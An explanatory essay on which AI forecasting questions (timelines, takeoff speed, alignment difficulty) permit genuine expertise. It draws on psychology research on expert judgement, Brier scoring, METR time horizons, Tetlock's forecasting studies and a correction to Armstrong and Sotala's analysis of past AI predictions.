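# Which AI forecasting questions permit genuine expertise

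## What it means to be an expert at forecasting AI

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and what will follow. Some forecasters survey people who work in the field. Others pool the predictions of volunteers on public websites, extend measured trends, or build mathematical models of what drives progress, such as the supply of computing power. Their questions differ greatly in difficulty. A forecaster may try to predict next year's score on a standard test, the year machines will outperform people at every kind of work, or the chance that people will lose control of machines that capable.

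Governments and companies make decisions that depend on AI forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory leaders planning research must anticipate where AI is heading. The review also shows how a survey gets into policy advice, since it is written mainly for US policymakers and its opening paragraph quotes a date for human-level AI from a survey of AI researchers. In 2024 war games described in the review, the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined advanced AI and how much time they thought remained. The AI developer Anthropic, in its safety policy, treats a model's ability to do AI research on its own as a threshold for stronger safeguards. A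 company with such a rule has to plan for the date when its models will cross the threshold, as does a legislature choosing when a safety law should take effect.

### Two senses of "expert"

In ordinary speech, an expert is somebody who knows a subject well. A researcher who can explain how engineers train a language model, and why one training method works better than another, is an expert on AI in this sense. Predicting what language models will do next year more accurately than other people is a different ability. The word "expert" is used for people with either ability, but a headline that begins "Experts predict" usually refers to people who know the subject well.

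*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and describes them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Grace and colleagues thought the researchers' familiarity with the technology put them in a good position to make educated guesses, but knew of no unusual forecasting skill among them. They also warned that the researchers might lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape the course of AI.

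Psychologists define expertise more strictly than people do in ordinary speech. Larrick and Feiler (2015) define it in *Expertise in Decision Making* as knowledge of a particular domain that comes from experience or training and leads to "superior, reproducible performance". "Superior" implies a comparison with somebody or something else. The performance must be reproducible because, among many forecasters who each make a few predictions, some will do well by chance. Larrick and Feiler contrast this standard with judging experts by their reputation or by the quality of their reasoning. An astrologer, for example, can reason consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour while making predictions that bear no relation to what happens.

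Self-assessment doesn't establish expertise either. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier survey of researchers, asked respondents to rate their own expertise on its questions from 0 ("none") to 9 ("expert"). Such ratings measure confidence, and Larrick and Feiler report only a modest correlation between people's claims to expertise and their later performance.

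Genuine expertise at forecasting is demonstrable skill at a forecasting task, beyond what simple rules or informed laypeople achieve. A simple rule might be "next year's improvement will equal last year's". An outsider who predicts test scores better than this rule year after year has shown genuine expertise, while an engineer who knows the field but does no better than the rule has not. Knowledge of AI may well help a forecaster, but it counts towards this expertise only if it improves the forecasts. The skill is also specific to the task, so a good record on test scores is weak evidence of skill at predicting unemployment.

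### Timelines, takeoff and alignment difficulty

Most of the contested questions about advanced AI belong to one of three families. One is timelines, which forecast when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The best-known example is the question Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task without human help, to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people. They told respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, regardless of adoption, and to ignore advantages that come from being human, as in jury service. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed years.

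Müller and Bostrom had used the same name for a less demanding standard, machines able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an even looser label with no agreed meaning. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use, so two forecasters who give different dates for "AGI" may be using different definitions rather than disagreeing.

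Takeoff is the period when AI speeds up its own development, and takeoff forecasts estimate how fast that happens. To make this measurable, METR (2025), which tests the abilities of AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments of forecasters. They asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines the gains from more computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

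The question is in effect about a threefold acceleration. Suppose, as a round number, that effective compute had grown tenfold a year, or a millionfold over six years. To grow by the same factor in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year, or tenfold every four months.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make highly capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Definitions vary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defined alignment by "human values and interests", which are not always what a developer intends. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine will carry out a request to the letter and may miss what the person wanted, then asked how hard this problem is "compared to other problems in AI", with answers such as "harder" and "much harder".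 The question contains no date and no event that could settle it.

Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This question is at least about an event, but it is a poor measure of how hard it is to control such AI. Someone may give a low probability because they think control looks easy, expect developers to take great care, or expect that nobody will build such systems.

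### Who answers the questions

AI researchers are the usual respondents in large surveys. Superforecasters, another group, are selected for a record of accurate forecasts. METR used the term for people who had finished in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, or who had been highly accurate on the public platform Good Judgment Open. Superforecasters have shown skill in the second sense of "expert", though mostly on politics and economics rather than AI.

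Company insiders may see unreleased models and internal results, but they also have a stake in the answer. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing most in AI often predict the fastest progress. Computer scientists typically predict when a capability will first exist, perhaps inside a single laboratory, while economists predict when it will affect productivity and jobs. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

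Genuine experts should forecast better than an informed layperson, so the public's forecasts provide a baseline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a monthly survey that makes this comparison possible, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

People described as experts can have different backgrounds. METR's pilot survey on takeoff had eight experts, whom the organisers invited for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three others had done machine learning research. All had some experience forecasting AI trends. They differed greatly from the conference authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, and METR cautions that they do not represent AI experts in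 general.

### How a forecast gets a score

Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, meaning that a stated rule settles it once people know the outcome. The result can surprise a casual reader. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists predicted when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

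When an outcome has no obvious measure, question writers rely on judges. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the AGI question resolves when more than half the panelists agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even with this detailed definition, a forecaster has to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology's progress.

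A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One can check calibration once enough questions have resolved, but it is a weak test on its own. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate which days will be wet.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

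Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Somebody who gives 80% to an event scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

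The last column below gives the average score on a set of events of which 80% happen.

| Stated probability | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average if 80% happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The honest answer, 80%, gives the best average score, and exaggerating confidence worsens it. In general, if events happen with frequency *q*, a forecaster who always says *p* has an average score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second remains unless the forecaster can find evidence that distinguishes the events that will happen from those that will not, and it is largest when *q* is near one half. Raw scores on different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, so a fair comparison of experts and laypeople requires both groups to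 answer the same questions.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Many of the AI forecasts that have resolved concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. Benchmarks give forecasters clear and frequent outcomes, but a benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading models once they all score near the maximum, which is known as saturation. Scores can also rise without the models becoming more capable if test questions have leaked into the training data.

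METR devised the time horizon partly to put results into more intuitive units. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time *t*. In simplified form the curve is

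chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With *b* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models typically finish the tasks they complete successfully much faster. The horizon does not imply that a model can do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of somebody who already knows the project. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although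 both are tenfold increases.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which produces this measure. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts were much too conservative. The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the leading models had nearly saturated METR's tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Cotra's forecast can't be scored until the end of the year, and Cotra's change of mind in March doesn't settle whether it was too low.

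### Three conditions for genuine expertise

Whether anyone can acquire genuine expertise on a question depends on three conditions: feedback, stability and decomposability. Feedback means forecasters learn, soon and unambiguously, whether their past forecasts were right. Stability means the relation between the available evidence and the outcomes stays the same long enough for somebody to learn it. Decomposability means forecasters can split the question into parts and check each separately. Larrick and Feiler's account of how people learn from experience includes conditions similar to feedback and stability.

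## What psychology says about tasks that experts can and cannot learn

By the early 1990s, psychologists held two opposite views of experts. Researchers who studied judgement and decision-making had found that experts made flawed decisions, partly because they relied on mental shortcuts. Cognitive scientists had found that experts were competent and thought differently from novices in nearly every way. In *Competence in experts*, James Shanteau (1992) argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had looked mainly at fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same.

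Shanteau proposed that competence depends on five components. Four belong to the expert: knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, the cognitive skills to make hard decisions, and good decision strategies. The fifth is a task with suitable characteristics, which he thought researchers had neglected. An expert who has the first four can still perform badly on an unsuitable task.

### Shanteau's list

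Shanteau listed characteristics of tasks that experts tend to do well, and paired each with a characteristic of tasks they tend to do badly. The "cases" in the table are whatever an expert has to judge, such as soil samples or patients.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| The cases stay the same | The cases keep changing |
| They judge objects | They judge how people behave |
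| They agree with each other about the cases | They disagree about the cases |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is hard to predict |
| People accept that they will make some mistakes | People expect hardly any mistakes |
| The same task comes up repeatedly | Each task is one of a kind |
| They find out how their decisions turned out | They don't find out |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective impressions |
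| They can split the problem into parts | They have to judge it as a whole |
| Tools that help with the decision are widely used | Few such tools are in use |

The list explicitly includes feedback and decomposability, and stability is close to a combination of unchanging cases and predictable problems. The row about errors, which may look reversed, likely reflects the fact that people who expect some errors look for them and learn from them, while people who are supposed never to err have reasons to hide them.

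*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that Shanteau found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups because they did some parts of their work well and others badly.

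We can't tell from these professions which characteristic matters most, because the characteristics tend to occur together. Grain inspection, for example, is repetitive and concerns things rather than behaviour. Many of the professions in which experts perform well also don't involve much forecasting. A livestock judge assesses an animal that is already in the ring. The list is still a useful set of warning signs, and Armstrong and Sotala later applied it to predictions about AI.

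### Regular environments and misplaced confidence

Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied people with impressive intuition, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. Both accepted that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue reminds the expert of something they have learned. It can therefore develop only if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has an adequate chance to learn them, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

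Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet these conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found real cues, including some that medical textbooks and journals did not yet contain. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but with practice they get better at finding favourable bets.

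Experts cannot tell from their own confidence whether they have this kind of skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. Confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, which is a poor measure of its quality. For example, five newspaper articles may agree only because they repeat the same rumour.

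Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. In one set of forecasts, it rained 90% of the time when they gave a 90% chance of rain.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers only some of a professional's tasks, and they believe it is the norm. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Such people can easily become overconfident, because they get plenty of confirmation on the tasks they do well and only delayed, ambiguous feedback on the others. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, likewise argue for assessing experts on specific tasks rather than general characteristics.

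Simple rules often predict at least as well as professionals. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical predictions, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and the rest showed no difference. The formulas were often wrong too, but unlike people, they produced the same answer to the same case every time.

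A 1970 experiment shows how much this inconsistency can reduce accuracy. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test, and fitted a statistical model to each clinician's answers. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a New York physician of the early 20th century who was known for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting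 the patients.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer made the distinction more precise in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015) by comparing the setting where people learn something with the setting where they apply it. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

One of their examples is a manager who uses a test to select job candidates. The manager never sees how people with low scores would have performed, because the firm doesn't hire them. Those it hires may do well because they get excellent mentors, regardless of what the test measured. The applicants may also change without the manager noticing, for instance because the local university has lowered its admission standards. Hiring more people would not necessarily fix any of these problems.

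A changing environment is usually wicked, but it can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change. Outcomes can therefore vary in a stable environment. For example, January is colder than July every year, so knowing the date helps a forecaster predict the temperature.

### How each condition produces skill, and how each fails alone

Forecasters learn from feedback which of their habits lead to errors. A weather forecaster who predicts rain too often learns of each mistake within a day and can adjust. But plentiful feedback is little help if the process being forecast keeps changing. Share traders learn every day whether they were right, but if public information reliably predicted a price rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. A pattern that made money last year may disappear once enough traders know about it.

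In a stable environment, old lessons apply to new cases, but people can't develop skill if they never learn the outcomes. A disorder may cause the same symptoms for decades, but a clinical psychologist may never find out for certain whether a particular patient had it. Long-range forecasts often have the same problem. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, notes that many of them are too imprecise to score. Even a precise forecast may become impossible to check if the agency that measured the variable stops doing so reliably.

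When a question is decomposable, forecasters can practise on its parts and find out which part they got wrong. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example set in 1997. One forecaster thinks North Korea has a 20% chance of surviving the next ten years, and a 90% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons if it does. Another gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of acquiring the weapons if it does. Both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007 at 18%.

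The North Korean regime survived and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The two forecasters look equally wrong if their answers are scored only as a whole. Scoring each part separately shows that the first understood the weapons programme and the second understood the regime, so each could learn from the other.

Splitting a question into parts does not help if the parts never resolve. Suppose an outcome requires five steps. A forecaster who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, arrives at about 33% for the outcome, and one who gives each step 60% arrives at about 8%. Both calculations are valid. If nobody ever finds out whether any of the steps happened, the two forecasters cannot learn whose estimates were better.

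### Tetlock's studies of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The topics included the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between states. In the basic method, which Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

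According to a summary of the results in the online magazine Cato Unbound, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Experts forecasting within their own fields struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating forecasts based on past frequencies when predicting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy.

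Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible" because historical developments are too complex. This conclusion went further than the evidence. Most of the forecasts in Tetlock's study covered one to five years, and Tetlock and colleagues later wrote that the study had no data bearing directly on whether longer forecasts were futile. They also pointed out that the study compared the experts with highly educated generalists, not the untrained newspaper readers Kahneman and Klein had described.

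A small set of longer-range forecasts could not be fully scored until 2022. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people, 4 of them specialists in nuclear weapons, how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put a similar list to 34 people, 11 of them nuclear specialists. The 1997 group, which included 9 specialists in border disputes, also answered 40 questions about whether national borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. In both years participants identified themselves as specialists based on their own work.

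The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "no change" rule assigns every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule uses how often the events happened in each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecaster | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
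| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| "No change" rule | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Nuclear specialists clearly beat the rules and the generalists at 10 and 25 years. At 5 years they only matched the rules, since almost nothing had happened by then. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

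Specialists and generalists beat the simple rules by similar margins when forecasting borders. The specialists knew more about secession and territorial disputes, but their forecasts weren't measurably better than those of other well-educated people.

Tetlock and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference between the two topics. They find it plausible that nuclear engineering rests on better-defined principles than the politics of borders. Luck may also have contributed. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the nuclear forecasts are repeated judgements of a short list of countries, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated forecasts would. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a realistic chance of success. The results are good evidence that long-range political forecasting doesn't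 always fail, but weak evidence about how often it succeeds.

The nuclear specialists also scored better on nuclear war. They had given it a 5% chance within ten years, while the generalists had given it 13%, and no nuclear war occurred. If one had, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists. The scores rest on a single outcome, so they can't show whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky.

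### How many forecasts it takes to show skill

A forecaster can make a lucky guess, so it takes a long record to demonstrate skill. Suppose somebody answers questions with two equally likely outcomes and is right 60% of the time in the long run. Someone else tosses a coin and is right 50% of the time. A test to tell them apart needs a limit on each kind of mistake. Let it pass a coin-flipper only 5% of the time, and detect the real forecaster 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of resolved questions needed is approximately

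*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and 80% limits. The square roots measure how much luck affects each person's results, and the denominator is the difference in skill. At ten resolved questions a year, the test takes about 15 years.

The number of questions needed to distinguish skill from luck depends heavily on how good the forecaster is. Somebody who is right 70% of the time needs about 37 questions, while somebody right 55% of the time needs more than 600. The calculation assumes the questions are independent. Ten questions that all depend on the same election supply little more evidence than one. And if 100 coin-flippers take the test, about five will pass, so a good record is weaker evidence of skill if somebody picked it out afterwards from a large group.

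A one-off event provides only one question for judging a forecaster. Suppose an observer thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be someone who is right 60% of the time or someone who guesses by flipping a coin. After one correct call, the probability that the forecaster is skilled rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. Stated probabilities contain more information than yes-or-no predictions, but a single outcome still can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

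### Theory in place of feedback

Kahneman and Klein set out to explain intuition, but a forecaster who reasons explicitly from a well-tested theory may not need to have learned from similar events. Astronomers, for example, can calculate the time and path of an eclipse a century away, even though none of them will get feedback on that forecast.

The objection is right that feedback on the event itself is unnecessary if the theory has already been tested enough elsewhere. Astronomers have compared the predicted and observed positions of the Moon and planets many times, and the eclipse follows from the same laws. Forecasters also don't have to collect all of this experience themselves. Larrick and Feiler describe how medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone, then refine that knowledge through practice with feedback.

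A theory needs a record of successful predictions that could have failed. Wide acceptance is not enough, as doctors believed for centuries that bloodletting cured illness. The forecast also has to fall within the conditions in which people have tested the theory. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an elegant, widely adopted formula that the financial industry used to estimate how closely the risks of different investments were linked. It ignored how mortgage failures could spread as falling house prices dragged down whole segments of the market.

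Even a correct theory gives accurate predictions only if the starting conditions are measured well and small errors in those measurements don't grow too quickly. Weather forecasters use well-tested physics, but tiny measurement errors can ruin a forecast within weeks. Errors in the measured position of the Moon grow far more slowly, so astronomers can predict an eclipse much further ahead than anyone can predict that day's cloud cover.

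The theory must also give a definite answer. If two people can apply it competently to the same facts and reach opposite forecasts, those forecasts depend largely on personal judgement, and that judgement needs its own track record. Tetlock and colleagues observe that rival schools of thought can explain away almost any awkward result afterwards. They propose that opponents design studies together and state beforehand how far each possible result would change their minds.

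Tested theory covers only parts of many questions. A nuclear specialist can use physics and engineering to work out much of what a country needs to build a bomb, but not to predict whether its government will want one or whether sanctions and alliances will dissuade it. For those predictions the specialist has to rely on judgement, which needs feedback from comparable cases.

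## What old predictions and surveys of AI researchers show

People have predicted the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used Shanteau's list of task characteristics to judge how well anyone could be expected to make such predictions. The only characteristic that clearly favoured good performance was that people expect these forecasts to contain errors. Nearly all the others were unfavourable. Nobody had built human-level AI or knew how to, so forecasters had only untested impressions to go on, and most would never get feedback.

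Armstrong and Sotala thought individual forecasters could still improve their chances by splitting the problem into parts, fitting a model to whatever data existed, or publishing interim predictions for others to check. Some did, but a surprisingly large number did none of these things, and a few relied only on their own feelings. One example Armstrong and Sotala cited was an earlier paper by Armstrong.

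### Ninety-five dated predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or, if the author gave probabilities, the year by which arrival was 50% likely. This took some guesswork, since "within thirty years", for example, could be a range or a deadline.

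Predictions were commonly fifty years apart, and seven were for dates after 2100. However, 34 of the 95 clustered between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala tested a popular theory that AI experts expect the technology just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected date of death.

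By 2012, 15 predictions had failed because their dates had passed without human-level AI. They tended to place it about as many years ahead as the other predictions did, and Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors. This comparison is weaker than it seems because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which largely rules out long-range predictions. The failed predictions would have been fairly short-range even if later forecasters had learned a great deal.

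Predictions that nobody can score yet still contain some information about accuracy, because they limit how accurate a group can be. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that the predicted years had a standard deviation of 26 years, leaving out those beyond 2100. If several people predict the year *d* of an event that happens in year *T*, then

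average of (*d* − *T*)² = variance of *d* + (average of *d* − *T*)²

The last term can't be negative, so with a standard deviation of 26 years, the group's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at least 26 years, no matter when AI arrives. One member may still be exactly right, but the spread doesn't show which one. The predictors also wrote decades apart and had different machines in mind, so part of the spread comes from changing evidence and definitions rather than poor judgement.

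The clustering of predictions around twenty years ahead is harder to interpret. A cynical explanation is that researchers choose a date close enough to make their work sound important but too far away to be proved wrong during their careers. The explanation could also be innocent. Someone who honestly thinks AI has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year will always say it has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, but that forecast takes no account of whether the technology is getting closer.

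### A misread spreadsheet column

Armstrong and Sotala found that graphs of expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical, and they concluded that expertise had added nothing. In their data, 21 of 62 expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions.

This finding came from misreading a spreadsheet. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had used the same data for other work. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for predictions that rested on "expert authority", which roughly meant that the predictor had relied on expert intuition, their own or someone else's, without giving further reasons. Exactly 62 predictions had this label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread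 the column.

The "non-experts" therefore included AI researchers who had given arguments for their dates, such as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel. At least five people appeared in both groups, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. For these reasons, it is not surprising that the groups looked alike.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general AI.

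| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers were the most optimistic and resembled futurists more than they resembled other AI researchers. This doesn't show that any group was more accurate. People who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it, so the AGI researchers' optimism may have come before their expertise. The predictors also chose to publish their views, so they may not have been typical of their fields.

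The correction does not affect the wide spread of the predictions or their overall cluster, because neither depends on the misread column. It also does not affect the argument from Shanteau's list. But it removes the only direct comparison between experts and laypeople, and therefore the evidence that knowledge of AI made no difference to these predictions.

Sarma and colleagues repeated the mistaken finding in their RAND review ten years after Grace published the correction, writing that expert forecasts in the 95 predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

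### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished two ways people might achieve human-level AI. One is "grind", or progress through hard work and money, which people are often quite good at predicting. Managers can estimate how long a project will take, provided they aren't directly involved in it. Even video games, which require a lot of creative work, usually come out without absurd delays. The best example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which averages out the efforts of many engineers.

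"Insight" is progress that depends on a new and unexpected idea. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when somebody would prove it, and its age suggested only that a proof was probably not imminent. AI would be even harder to predict if it required new insights, because nobody knew what those insights were, while mathematicians at least knew what they were trying to prove. The forecast would be somewhat easier if any of several insights could lead to AI, but a forecaster would need good grounds for believing that.

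The distinction helps find gaps in an argument. Many of the old predictions were that AI would arrive when computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. The growth of computing power is grind, and forecasters could extrapolate it. But they often gave no argument for the separate judgement that enough computing power would produce AI. Armstrong and Sotala thought that only a few proposals, including those to scan a human brain and simulate it, came with a convincing case that grind would be enough.

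Forecasters can misjudge which kind of problem they face. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They were badly wrong, although Armstrong and colleagues judge that their forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time. McCarthy's group had built computers and solved hard problems with them, and had divided the work sensibly into parts.

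The Dartmouth group had good feedback on problems they could state formally, and seem to have assumed that language was another such problem. Their plan could be broken into parts, but nobody had experience with the ones that turned out to be difficult. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade as unexpected difficulties appeared. Dreyfus is only one outsider, and he is famous because he was right, so his case is poor evidence that outsiders generally forecast better.

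### Four surveys of AI researchers

Published predictions come from people who chose to make them, while a survey can also reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date, and can ask everyone the same questions. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI venues four times, beginning in 2016, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated nearly all of the earlier questions.

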